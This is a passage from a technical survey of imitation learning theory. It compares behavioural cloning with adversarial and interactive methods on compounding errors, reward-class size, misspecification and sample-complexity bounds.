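A more basic objection to applying the log-loss theorem to robots is that a learner cannot exactly reproduce a deterministic expert's action when that action is a real number (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*). Each action in Walker2d is six real numbers, so practically every episode contains a disagreement. This makes $q$ effectively 1, and the bound then allows the clone to lose all the reward.

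They prove this for a simple learning problem. An unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a slope of at most 1, and the learner sees its exact value at $N$ random points. The learner can predict the function elsewhere with an average error of order $1/N$. But in the worst case, its prediction at a new point has zero probability of being exactly right, however large $N$ is. The Hellinger distance to a deterministic expert is then at its maximum, so the log loss gives no useful guarantee. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) restates the rates of Foster and colleagues and notes the same limitation.

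The Walker2d expert was also deterministic, so by this argument the theorem does not strictly cover that experiment. The flat curve is still evidence about BC on Walker2d, but it needs another explanation.

Rounding actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error can grow during the episode. The expert can instead add random noise. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), for Gaussian policies with a fixed number of parameters, the complexity of the policy class then depends only logarithmically on the noise level. But the noise makes the expert stochastic, so the slower rate applies unless the noise has little effect on the reward.

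BC can still do well if its actions are only close to the expert's, as long as small deviations stay small. Control theorists call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a very strong form of this condition. For any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

$$\|s_{h+1}-s'_{h+1}\|\le C\rho^{h}\|s_1-s'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{h}C\rho^{h-k}\|a_k-a'_k\|,\qquad \rho<1.$$

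The error of behavioural cloning can provably grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the effect of a single wrong action shrinks by a constant factor per step. This can happen even if the effect shrinks this way both in the system on its own and in the system under the expert's control.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of constants, the state is a pair of numbers $(x,y)$, the action is a pair $(u,v)$, and the next state is

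$$\text{system 1:}\quad x'=1.4x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=-0.6x+0.2y+v,$$

$$\text{system 2:}\quad x'=-0.9x+0.6y+u,\qquad y'=0.2y+v.$$

Without control, both systems return to zero. The expert for system 1 applies $u=-1.4x-0.6y$ and $v=0.6x$, and the expert for system 2 applies $u=0.9x-0.6y$ and $v=0$. Both experts bring $x$ to zero in one step.

All the informative demonstrations start with $x=0$. Both experts then apply $u=-0.6y$ and $v=0$, so $x$ stays at zero and $y$ shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step. The data do not show which system the learner is in, or how the expert would respond if $x$ were not zero.

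A smooth clone that matches these demonstrations must be approximately $u=kx-0.6y$ near zero, for some number $k$. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1.4+k$ in system 1 and by $k-0.9$ in system 2. These factors are always 2.3 apart, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. In that system, 50 steps are enough for an error of 0.001 in $x$ to grow to about 1. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert.

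In the full construction, half of the episodes start in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The small errors it makes there push $x$ away from zero. If $\varepsilon_N$ is the size of the error achievable on the expert's own states with $N$ demonstrations, then for any learner there is a problem in the family on which its loss is at least of order

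$$\min\big(1.05^H\varepsilon_N,\ c\big),$$

where $c$ depends on how smooth the clone is. At 100 steps, the factor $1.05^H$ is about 130.

This theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics and cannot practise. It also assumes that the clone is a smooth policy that uses only the current state, and that any added noise is independent of that state. It doesn't restrict the training method, so it covers adversarial methods that learn from recordings alone, and even offline reinforcement learning with the true reward.

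More complicated policies can avoid this problem. In the example, a clone could alternate between the two experts' responses to $x$, which brings $x$ to zero within two steps in either system. Simchowitz and colleagues also tested common robotics methods on a system of this kind. For ordinary BC with squared error, the error in rollouts increased during training while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions ended up better than any learned policy, because the system damps them. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary BC, and committing to chunks of several actions avoided the exponential growth. The policy does not react to the state during a chunk, so the system's own stability can reduce the error. This may be one reason so many cloned robot policies fail without action chunking.

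Better data also help ordinary BC, which avoids exponential growth in the loss even in systems that are unstable without control if the expert's states are spread out smoothly in every direction, for example by added noise. Without such data, every offline method can fail in unstable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such systems in which the loss grows like $2^H$ up to a constant, whatever policy the learner uses.

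A learner that can practise in the environment can tell the two systems apart. If it starts with a small positive $x$ and $y=0$ and does nothing, $x$ stays positive in system 1 and turns negative in system 2, so after one step it can work out which expert to copy. Simchowitz and colleagues confirm that a learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, though finding them might take a lot of computation. This supports the view that AIL gains from its access to the environment, but it does not prove that GAIL's training would find a stabilising policy. Simchowitz and colleagues leave the benefits and limits of practice in continuous control as an open question.

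## Is a reward easier to learn than a policy?

Practice in the environment might also reduce how much a learner needs from demonstrations. BC has to use them to pick one policy from its policy class Π, whereas an adversarial learner can use them just to compare the rewards in a reward class $R$, and learn by practice how to earn each one. If $R$ is much smaller than Π, fewer demonstrations should be enough. Li and colleagues used this idea to build MB-AIL, the model-based method from the test with 64 demonstrations.

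### What the demonstrations have to settle

Suppose that the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1 under every candidate reward. The learner can estimate the expert's average total under a candidate $r$ by scoring the $N$ demonstrations with $r$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, all $|R|$ estimates are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|R|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

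of the true averages with probability at least $1-\delta$. The expert's own policy therefore comes within this error of the recorded average under every candidate, and a learner with enough practice can find a policy that falls no further short. If $R$ contains the true reward, that policy's imitation gap is at most twice the error. The size of Π does not appear in the formula, because the learner measures its own performance in rollouts.

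With 20 states and two actions, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic policies that use the same state-to-action table at every step, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about 13.9. With ten candidate rewards, $\log|R|$ is about 2.3, roughly a sixth as large. These numbers are terms in two upper bounds, so they don't show that BC needs six times as many demonstrations.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, 2025) credit Syed and Schapire's 2007 method with a bound of this kind. They also argue that a small reward class is a weaker assumption than a small policy class, at least in one-step problems where the expert always answers correctly. Any policy class yields a reward class that is no larger, because each policy defines a reward of 1 for the answers it might give and 0 for all others. A learner that does well under the reward built from the expert's policy also does well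 under the true reward.

A small reward class can correspond to a much larger policy class. Suppose there are 20 questions with three correct answers each. A single reward is then compatible with $7^{20}$ policies that choose evenly among some of the correct answers to each question, so $\log|\Pi|$ is at least 38.9 while $\log|R|$ is 0. BC tries to learn which correct answers the expert prefers, even though this preference does not affect the reward. If every question has only one correct answer, the reward determines the policy, and learning a reward loses this advantage.

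### How MB-AIL works

In longer problems, the learner also has to find out how to earn a reward. MB-AIL does this in $K$ rounds:

1. The learner rolls out its current policy for one episode and stores it.
2. It chooses a new reward $r^k$ that favours the expert over the policies tried so far. The choice follows a no-regret rule, so over many rounds it does almost as well as the best single reward in hindsight. A reward aimed only at the latest policy could swing back and forth as the policy changed.
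3. It fits a model of the transitions to its stored rollouts. It keeps every model in a class $P$ whose log-likelihood is close to that of the best one.
4. It plans optimistically, by picking the policy and the surviving model that together promise the highest total under $r^k$. If the promise is false, the next rollout provides evidence against that model.

At the end, the algorithm picks one of the $K$ policies at random. It uses the demonstrations only in step 2 and never copies the expert's actions. For robots, Li and colleagues approximate steps 3 and 4 with seven neural network models and train the policy on the most promising of the rollouts they generate.

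To see why this works, write $G_r(\pi)$ for the imitation gap of a policy π under the reward $r$, and $r^*$ for the true reward. The final gap, averaged over the random choice of policy, is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(G_{r^*}(\pi^k)-G_{r^k}(\pi^k)\big)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K G_{r^k}(\pi^k).$$

The no-regret rule keeps the first sum small because the chosen rewards reveal nearly as large a gap as $r^*$ would. Optimism keeps the second small because, as long as the true dynamics are among the surviving models, the planned total is at least what the expert would earn under $r^k$. The learner can then fall short of the expert only to the extent that its model is wrong about the states it visits, which are the states where it collects data.

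Let ε be the acceptable imitation gap, as a share of the largest possible total reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms of $K$, $H$ and $N$, the numbers of demonstrations and rollouts that suffice are

$$N\approx\frac{\sigma_E^2\log|R|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\log|R|}{\varepsilon},\qquad K\approx\frac{1+\sigma^2\big(d\log|P|+\log|R|\big)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{d\log|P|+\log|R|}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward across episodes, under the candidate reward that makes it largest, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest such variance for any policy the planner might choose. The eluder dimension $d$ is roughly the number of state-action pairs, taken in sequence, on which a model can be wrong despite fitting all the earlier ones. The horizon does not appear because no episode's total reward can exceed 1.

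The theorem requires the true reward, the true dynamics and the optimal policy to lie in their respective classes. Infinite classes must also be simple enough for a finite set of functions to approximate closely. If $R$ contains only the true reward, $\log|R|$ is zero and the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations. However, Viano and colleagues prove that even a known reward can be insufficient for efficient learning when the dynamics have no structure to exploit.

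### The earlier model-free result

*Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPT-AIL, which already had a bound in terms of $\log|R|$. OPT-AIL also uses no-regret reward updates, but it learns a function $Q$ that predicts future reward instead of learning a model of the dynamics. Training moves each prediction closer to the sum of the current reward and the next prediction, and adds a bonus for a high predicted total at the start. The bonus makes the learner optimistic, so it explores.

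On the same scale, OPT-AIL needs on the order of $\log|R|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, and its bound on rollouts contains a factor of $H^2$ that is absent from MB-AIL's bound. OPT-AIL also makes stronger assumptions about the class of $Q$ functions, which must contain the optimal $Q$ function for every candidate reward and the result of each step of the prediction update.

In the 2024 paper, OPT-AIL's bound is better than BC's by a factor of order $H$. But the BC bound assumes a separate policy for each step, and using a single shared policy removes the factor. The remaining difference is again between $\log|R|$ and $\log|\Pi|$.

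### Why random environments favour behavioural cloning

Li and colleagues compare the demonstrations that MB-AIL needs with those that BC needs according to Foster and colleagues' log-loss bound:

| Expert | Environment | BC | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | deterministic | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $\log\lvert R\rvert/\varepsilon$ |
| deterministic | random | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma^2\log\lvert R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
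| random | either | $\sigma^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2\log\lvert R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |

Behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation differ in their dependence on ε only when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment. Behavioural cloning uses only the expert's choice of action, so what happens afterwards is irrelevant. An adversarial learner compares average total rewards, which depend on chance outcomes in the environment.

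In the two-state problem of Swamy and colleagues, a learner that matched a chance excess in 100 demonstrations chose a different action from the expert's and lost 5% of the possible reward, while BC lost nothing. This can happen even with only two candidate rewards, one for each state. Halving this kind of error takes four times as many demonstrations, hence the $1/\varepsilon^2$ scaling.

The next table gives both bounds for the earlier count of 13.9 against 2.3, in a random environment with a deterministic expert. It omits constants and sets $\sigma_E^2$ to ¼, the largest possible variance for totals between 0 and 1.

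| Acceptable gap | Demonstrations, BC | Demonstrations, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69 | 26 |
| 10% | 139 | 81 |
| 5% | 277 | 276 |
| 1% | about 1400 | about 6000 |

The smaller reward class helps when a rough imitation is good enough, but behavioural cloning has the better bound when the gap between the imitator's and the expert's performance has to be very small.

The first row of the comparison matters less than it seems to. MB-AIL's analysis assumes a fixed starting state. If the expert and the environment are also deterministic, all demonstrations are identical, so those after the first add no information. If the starting state varies, it acts like a random first transition and the second row applies. This may still hurt AIL only slightly, because $\sigma_E^2$ measures how much the expert's total reward varies, and a good Hopper expert gets nearly the same total in every episode.

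The symbol $\sigma^2$ also means different things for the two methods. For BC it covers only variation from the expert's random choices, whereas for MB-AIL it includes the environment's randomness too. AIL can therefore have the larger variance in the last row as well.

Li and colleagues call the difference in the second row a fundamental gap between BC and AIL, which seems too strong. MB-TAIL, the 2023 method that clones half of the demonstrations before adversarial training, needs only order $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert in any tabular problem, random or not. The slower rate applies to learners that use the recorded actions only through average totals.

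### Lower bounds

Li and colleagues also prove that on some problems, no imitation method can succeed with fewer than order $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, however much it interacts with the environment. In their construction, the first action affects the chance of reaching a state that gives a reward, and the actions taken in that state affect the reward's size. The expert favours the right actions only slightly, so each demonstration contains little information. Because this expert is random, the result does not show that order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is necessary for deterministic experts. The lower bound also lacks the factor $\log|R|$, so it is still open whether a larger reward class requires more demonstrations at this rate.

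The lower bound on rollouts is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2(\log|P|)^2e^{-N}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Li and colleagues conclude that MB-AIL's use of rollouts is close to optimal when demonstrations are scarce. But the factor $e^{-N}$ in their lower bound shrinks so quickly with the number of demonstrations $N$ that "scarce" has to mean a handful. With the 64 demonstrations in their own experiments, the factor is about $10^{-28}$, so the bound on the number of rollouts needed is practically zero.

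### Faster rates from regularisation

Zhou and colleagues bring both the number of demonstrations and the number of rollouts to order $1/\varepsilon$, even when the expert is stochastic, by adding two penalties to the game. One grows with the square of the learned reward, and the other with the KL divergence between the learner's policy and a reference policy.

A one-number example shows why this helps. Let Δ be how much more often the expert visits some state than the learner does, and suppose the reward learner picks a number $r$ between −1 and 1 to maximise $r\Delta$. The best choice is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of Δ. If the estimate of Δ is off by 0.05, the sign can be wrong, which lowers $r\Delta$ by up to 0.1. With a penalty, the reward learner maximises $r\Delta-r^2/2$ instead, and the best choice is $r=\Delta$. The same error then lowers the penalised objective by only $0.05^2/2$,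 or 0.00125. Estimation errors shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, so this loss, which depends on their square, shrinks like $1/N$. The policy penalty has the same effect on planning errors.

These losses, however, are losses in the penalised game. Zhou and colleagues bound a regularised gap, not the ordinary imitation gap, and they warn that the rate does not carry over. A rough conversion shows why. Let α and τ be the strengths of the reward and policy penalties. If the reference policy acts uniformly at random and per-step rewards lie between −1 and 1, the ordinary gap is at most

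$$\text{regularised gap}+\frac{\alpha H}{2}+\tau H\log|A|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. To make the last two terms as small as ε, both penalties have to shrink in proportion to ε. But the numbers of demonstrations and rollouts in the theorem grow like $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ and $1/(\tau\varepsilon)$, so both are then of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ again.

A similar caution applies to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), which proves that an entropy-regularised method achieves an error of order $1/N$ when rewards are weighted sums of known features. This error is a KL divergence between the distributions of whole episodes, and the standard conversion to an imitation gap takes its square root, which gives $1/\sqrt N$.

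### How small is the reward class in practice?

The comparison of 2.3 with 13.9 depended on someone having narrowed the rewards down to ten. If each of the 40 state-action pairs can have any reward between 0 and 1, the largest imitation gap always occurs at a reward made up of zeros and ones, so it is enough to consider those $2^{40}$ rewards. The logarithm of that number is 27.7, twice the figure for the policy class. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses AIL with this unrestricted class, and the number of demonstrations in its bound grows with $|S||A|$.

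Rewards are not obviously easier to learn with neural networks either. For Hopper, a discriminator with two hidden layers of 256 units has 69,889 parameters, and a policy network of the same shape has 69,635. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, $\log|R|$ can be as large as 1.55 million, which makes the bound useless for any realistic data set. A penalty on the discriminator's gradients rules out many of these functions, and finer measures of complexity would give smaller values, but the same is true of a regularised policy network. There is therefore no general reason to expect $R$ to be smaller than the policy class.

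Under one choice of rewards, adversarial imitation has no advantage over BC, even with unlimited rollouts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the adversarial game with a bonus for the policy's entropy, and let the candidate rewards be $\log p(a\mid s)$ for each policy $p$ in Π. For such a reward, the best policy is $p$ itself, and its reward and entropy bonus add up to zero. The expert's total reward on the demonstrations is their log-likelihood under $p$. Choosing the reward that minimises the gap between the best policy and the expert therefore maximises this likelihood, which is what BC does. Any advantage has to come from restricting the reward class.

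Li and colleagues tested the premise by changing the sizes of their networks. Halving the width of the reward network, or removing one of its two layers, reduced the score by less than 2%, but the score collapsed when they cut the policy's layers to 256 units. They take this as support for $\log|R|<\log|\Pi|$. The first result suggests that a simple reward is enough. The second is less convincing. If the task was Walker2d, a clone with layers of the same width did much better, so a network of that size can represent a much better policy than the one MB-AIL found. The test also kept the number of demonstrations fixed, although the theory is about how many are needed for a class of a given size.

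A second test varied the reward class directly. A learner moved around a 9 by 9 grid, where its actions sometimes failed, and had one demonstration of 20 steps. It rewarded itself for state-action pairs that matched the demonstration, but had to use the same reward throughout each block of cells. When every cell was its own block, it did about as well as BC. With large blocks it came close to the best possible score. This fits the theory, but the blocks also gave the learner information about which cells were alike, while BC acted at random in every cell missing from the demonstration. A BC learner that had to take the same action throughout each block would have been a fairer comparison.

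The account is most convincing when someone knows which features matter. In Abbeel and Ng's grid of 128 by 128 cells, the reward had 64 unknown weights, while $\log|\Pi|$ would exceed 11,000 even with two actions per cell. Comparing the two classes therefore predicts that their method would do much better than copying the expert, as it did.

A small class must also contain the true reward, or at least an equivalent one. Xu, Chen and colleagues show that the learner can add to the reward a term of the form

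$$-\Phi(s)+\mathbb{E}\big(\Phi(s')\big),$$

where Φ is any function of the state (zero once the episode has ended) and $s'$ is the next state. Over an episode the terms cancel in expectation, except for the one at the start, which no policy can influence. All comparisons between policies stay the same. The learner therefore doesn't have to identify the true reward, which demonstrations alone could not reveal anyway.

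If the class contains no equivalent reward, a learner can match the expert under every reward in the class and still do badly. This may be why the two feature-matching methods in Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments did well on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant. GAIL, which has a much larger reward class, did well on Ant, though the experiments don't establish whether the restricted rewards caused the other two methods to fail there.

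## What changes when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy?

A learner's policy class can also be too small. Most of the guarantees so far are for realizable problems, in which the class contains the expert's policy and enough data and training could make the copy perfect. In a misspecified problem, the learner keeps making mistakes however many demonstrations it gets, so it has to choose which mistakes to make. This happens when a small network copies a large one, or when a robot copies a person who sees better or jumps higher.

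### Choosing which errors to make

Suppose a large network controls a walking robot, and each step has a 5% chance of landing on ice. The network takes fast steps on dry floor and slow steps on ice, earning one point per step. A slow step on dry floor would earn half a point, and a fast step on ice would make the robot fall, which ends all reward. A small network has to copy the large one but cannot tell ice from dry floor in the camera image, so it must take fast steps with the same probability on both.

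BC with the log loss copies the average frequency, so the clone steps fast 95% of the time and has a 4.75% chance of falling at each step. More demonstrations would only make its estimate of the 95% more accurate.

| Policy | Agreement with the expert, in the expert's states | Average overlap with the expert's state-action distribution | Reward over 1000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC's clone | 90.5% | 1.9% | about 20 |
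| Always slow | 5% | 5% | 525 |

Behavioural cloning weights each error by how often the expert visits the state, regardless of the error's consequences. A learner that trains on its own rollouts gets data on the falls its errors cause. TV-AIL would choose slow steps here because they make the learner's distribution overlap more with the expert's.

But the margin is small and can reverse. If ice appeared on only 1% of steps, always stepping fast would give an overlap of 9.9% and always stepping slowly 1%, although the slow policy would still earn 505 points and the fast one only 99. State-action matching gives no more credit for a slow step on dry floor than for a step spent lying on the ground. A discriminator given only the states would favour slow steps in both cases. The penalty for an error therefore depends on the reward class, even when rollouts show the error's consequences.

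DAgger would not solve this problem either. The expert would still recommend a fast step in 95% of the states that an upright learner reaches, so DAgger would learn roughly the same policy as BC. The learner needs information about how bad each mistake is as well as which action is right.

### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* divides imitation problems into three regimes, according to what the learner needs besides unlimited demonstrations:

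| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state the learner reaches? | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | no | yes, if only rarely | demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | an interactive expert |

In the middle regime, let $C$ be the largest ratio of the learner's probability of visiting a state to the expert's. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the states the expert visits, its error rate is at most $C\varepsilon$ on the states it visits itself. BC's imitation gap is then at most $C\mu H\varepsilon$, or $H^2\varepsilon$ if that is smaller. With $H=1000$ steps, $\varepsilon=0.001$, $C=20$ and $\mu=1$, the first bound is 20 points and the second is 1000.

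A family of methods called ALICE uses a simulator to remove the factor $C$. One version runs the learner, estimates how much more often it visits each recorded state than the expert did, and uses that ratio to weight the recorded action in BC's loss. A limited network then fits best in the states it will visit. ALICE needs the same simulator access as GAIL. If γ is the error in the estimated weights and ε now stands for the weighted error rate, the gap is at most $\mu H(\varepsilon+\gamma)$.

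Weighting errors by how often the learner itself visits each state could plausibly help self-driving cars. A driver who is braking will usually still be braking a moment later, so a clone that can see its own previous action learns to repeat it. It makes few errors on the recorded data, but once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. The weighting would make such states count for more, provided the recordings contain some examples of how to leave them.

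The regimes describe what theory can guarantee, so individual problems can differ. On ice, the clone ends up on the ground, where the expert never goes, so this problem is in the hard regime. Yet a learner with a simulator could discover that slow steps are better, which it could not learn from an expert who only names actions. ALICE's weighting would not help either, because it would give ice and dry floor equal weight. Its bound is also useless when μ is close to $H$.

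According to *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, the standard benchmarks are all in the easy regime. With 25 demonstrations, BC scored 3258 on Hopper against the expert's 3554, 5349 on Walker2d against 5496, and 4605 on HalfCheetah against 4487. Ho and Ermon's clone did far worse on Walker2d, but it was trained on thinned demonstrations. The 25-demonstration scores left ALICE almost no room to improve, so they do not test its advantage. They also make misspecification an unlikely explanation for AIL's lead on these tasks.

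### What the log loss loses

The log loss can avoid compounding errors in realizable problems, but this guarantee fails under misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the learned policy with the best one in the class. They measure the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ between each policy's distribution of whole episodes and the expert's, and look for guarantees of the form

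$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^E)\le \kappa\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^E)+\text{estimation error}.$$

The estimation error vanishes with enough data, but κ remains. If the total reward is at most 1, the imitation gap grows with $\sqrt\kappa$. Ignoring constants, a policy class whose best policy is at distance 0.01 from the expert gives a gap of about 1% when κ is 1 and about 32% when κ is 1000.

For BC with the log loss, κ can be infinite. Suppose one candidate policy copies the expert perfectly except in one episode out of 1000, where it gives zero probability to an action the expert takes. Once such an episode appears in the data, this candidate's likelihood is zero. BC then ranks it below any policy that gives every recorded action some probability, even one that acts at random.

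If every candidate gives each action at least $1/W$ of the expert's probability, a single episode can raise a candidate's log loss above the expert's by at most $H\log W$. With 1000 steps and $W=2$, that is 693, about the same as adding 0.69 in each of 1000 episodes. BC may therefore reject a policy that is right in almost every episode in favour of one that is noticeably wrong in all of them. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that κ is at most of order $H\log W/\delta$ with probability $1-\delta$, and that the factor of $H$ is unavoidable for this loss.

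The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, reduces κ to a constant with the same demonstrations and no rollouts. It compares the probabilities that two candidates assign to all the actions in an episode, using a bounded function of their ratio instead of the logarithm, so no episode can count for more than 1. It then picks the candidate that does best against its strongest competing candidate. The demonstrations therefore contain enough information to avoid this loss, but the estimator is impractical for neural networks because it requires a search over pairs of policies and its objective does not split into separate steps.

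Two less demanding changes help, though neither removes the factor of $H$. The learner can train several clones on separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among them, which removes the factor of $1/\delta$. If the expert is a network whose action probabilities are available, the learner can mix a small amount of them into each candidate policy's probabilities, which removes the dependence on $W$.

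Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step has a κ of at least order $H$ on some problem, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a class whose best policy has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$, so the practical importance of this lower bound is unclear. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make κ constant for models that compute action probabilities from weighted sums of known features. With two actions, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a κ of $H/K$ for any fixed $K$, though a larger $K$ requires more computation.

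Distance between whole episodes is also a very strict measure. In the ice example, every policy the small network can represent is at almost the maximum distance from the expert, so even the ρ-estimator's guarantee gives no useful bound, although one of these policies earns more than half the reward. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* and show that misspecification can favour an interactive expert even when $H$ is 1 and errors cannot compound.

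### When rollouts are enough

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study learners that can practise but cannot query the expert. They first suppose that the learner knows the dynamics. Their method STILE finds, for each pair of policies, the function of states and actions that best separates the two. It then picks the policy whose largest difference from the demonstrations on any of these functions is smallest. If $m$ is the smallest total absolute difference between the expert's state-action distribution and that of any policy in the class, the imitation gap is at most

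$$\frac{3m}{1-\gamma}+\text{order }\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}}.$$

This grows only linearly with the effective horizon. However, comparing every pair of policies is infeasible for neural networks, and the bound is uninformative once $m$ exceeds ⅓.

An efficient method needs further assumptions when the learner's policy class $\Pi$ does not contain the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and others, under which a learner with such a class needs on the order of $|\Pi|$ queries, where $|\Pi|$ can be as large as $2^H$ for a task of $H$ steps. With 30 steps, that can be a billion queries. The bound holds even if the learner can ask for the expert's value of any action, or try any action in any state of a simulator and see the true reward.

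The assumption they propose limits how much improvement is out of the learner's reach. Write $A^\pi_r(s,a)$ for the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward it earns under $r$ than the policy π would earn from the same state, if π takes over afterwards. Their completeness error is

$$\varepsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,r\in R}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^E}}\max_a A^\pi_r(s,a)-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^E}}A^\pi_r\big(s,\pi'(s)\big)\Big).$$

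The first term is the best possible one-step improvement on π in the expert's states, and the second is the best improvement a policy in the class can make. The error can be small even if no policy in the class acts like the expert, as long as some policy in the class earns nearly as much reward.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between updating a reward and improving the policy, as other adversarial methods do. But it starts its practice episodes in recorded states, so it does not have to find its own way to them. It learns the last step first and works backwards. With unlimited demonstrations and $n$ rounds, the imitation gap is at most

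$$H\varepsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}+H\sqrt{\frac{\log|R|}{n}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the error left by reinforcement learning. More practice can shrink the last two terms. The loss from misspecification is fixed, but it grows only linearly with the horizon.

In the ice example, $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is 0.475 if $R$ contains only the true reward. A robot that always steps slowly could gain half a point on each dry step, but the small network cannot get that gain without falling on ice. Over 1000 steps, the first term is 475 points, which is exactly what the slow policy loses. A larger reward class can raise $\varepsilon_\Pi$, because the learner must then do well under every reward in it.

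The guarantee requires a simulator that can start in any recorded state, which GAIL does not use. It also does not account for whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that their condition does not capture problems like the cliff, where recovery is impossible after a single mistake.

Starting in the expert's states can also waste practice if the learner could never reach them. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged ant had to cross a maze, and a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR started in states from the best policy available to the learner, and it was the only method using rollouts that solved the maze. Two adversarial methods failed, one that always started at the entrance and one that started in the expert's states. In another experiment, the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the expert's. BC did poorly,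 and GUITAR learned faster than the method with ordinary starts.

GUITAR had a lot of help in these tests, because its starting states came from an optimal policy for the learner's own maze or body. One BC baseline trained on that policy's data combined with the expert's, but none trained on that policy's data alone, which would have made the problem realizable. The maze also shows that ordinary rollouts may not be enough when good behaviour is hard to find.

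### Learning the expert's values

With an interactive expert, the learner can succeed even if it cannot represent the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues prove that a function class $\mathcal{Q}$ is enough if it contains the expert's value function $Q^{\pi^E}$, which gives the expected total reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards.

A value function can be much simpler to represent than a policy. In one example, each observation consists of $n$ bits that together encode one hidden bit. The expert chooses action 0 or 1 according to the hidden bit. Both actions are equally good, while a third leads to a bad state. The code could be any rule that assigns half of the observations to each value of the hidden bit. With $n=20$, a policy class that covers all the possible experts must contain more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ policies. A family of value functions with two adjustable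 numbers covers all of them, because values do not depend on the code. Always taking action 0 is optimal, so the control problem is easy and the example concerns only what the learner has to represent.

Their algorithm, OVI, learns a separate policy for each step, in order. At step $h$ it works as follows:

1. It runs the policies already learned for the earlier steps many times, and asks the expert for the right action in each state $s_i$ reached at step $h$.
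2. It starts with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. It picks the function in $\mathcal{Q}$ under which the expert's answers $a_i^E$ look best compared with the current policy:
$$Q^k=\arg\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\sum_i\big(Q(s_i,a_i^E)-Q(s_i,\pi^k)\big).$$
4. It multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q^k(s,a)}$ and rescales, where η is the step size. Actions that $Q^k$ rates highly become more likely.
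5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, averages the resulting policies, and moves on to step $h+1$.

The distribution of states at step $h$ depends only on the policies at earlier steps, so it stays fixed while OVI learns the policy for step $h$. The algorithm chooses from a class of functions $\mathcal{Q}$ that includes the true $Q^{\pi^E}$. If the learner and the expert differ little under every function in $\mathcal{Q}$, the performance difference lemma therefore bounds the imitation gap.

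For an acceptable gap of $g$ and a reward bound $B$, the number of expert queries that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{H^5B^4\log|A|\,\log|\mathcal{Q}|}{g^4}.$$

The formula does not depend on the size of the policy class. But with 100 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and a gap of 0.1, it gives about $10^{14}$ queries before the two logarithms are included. A variant called OVI+ reduces the count to order $H^3B^2\log|\mathcal{Q}|/g^2$, about $10^8$ here before the logarithm, though it still needs as many rollouts as OVI.

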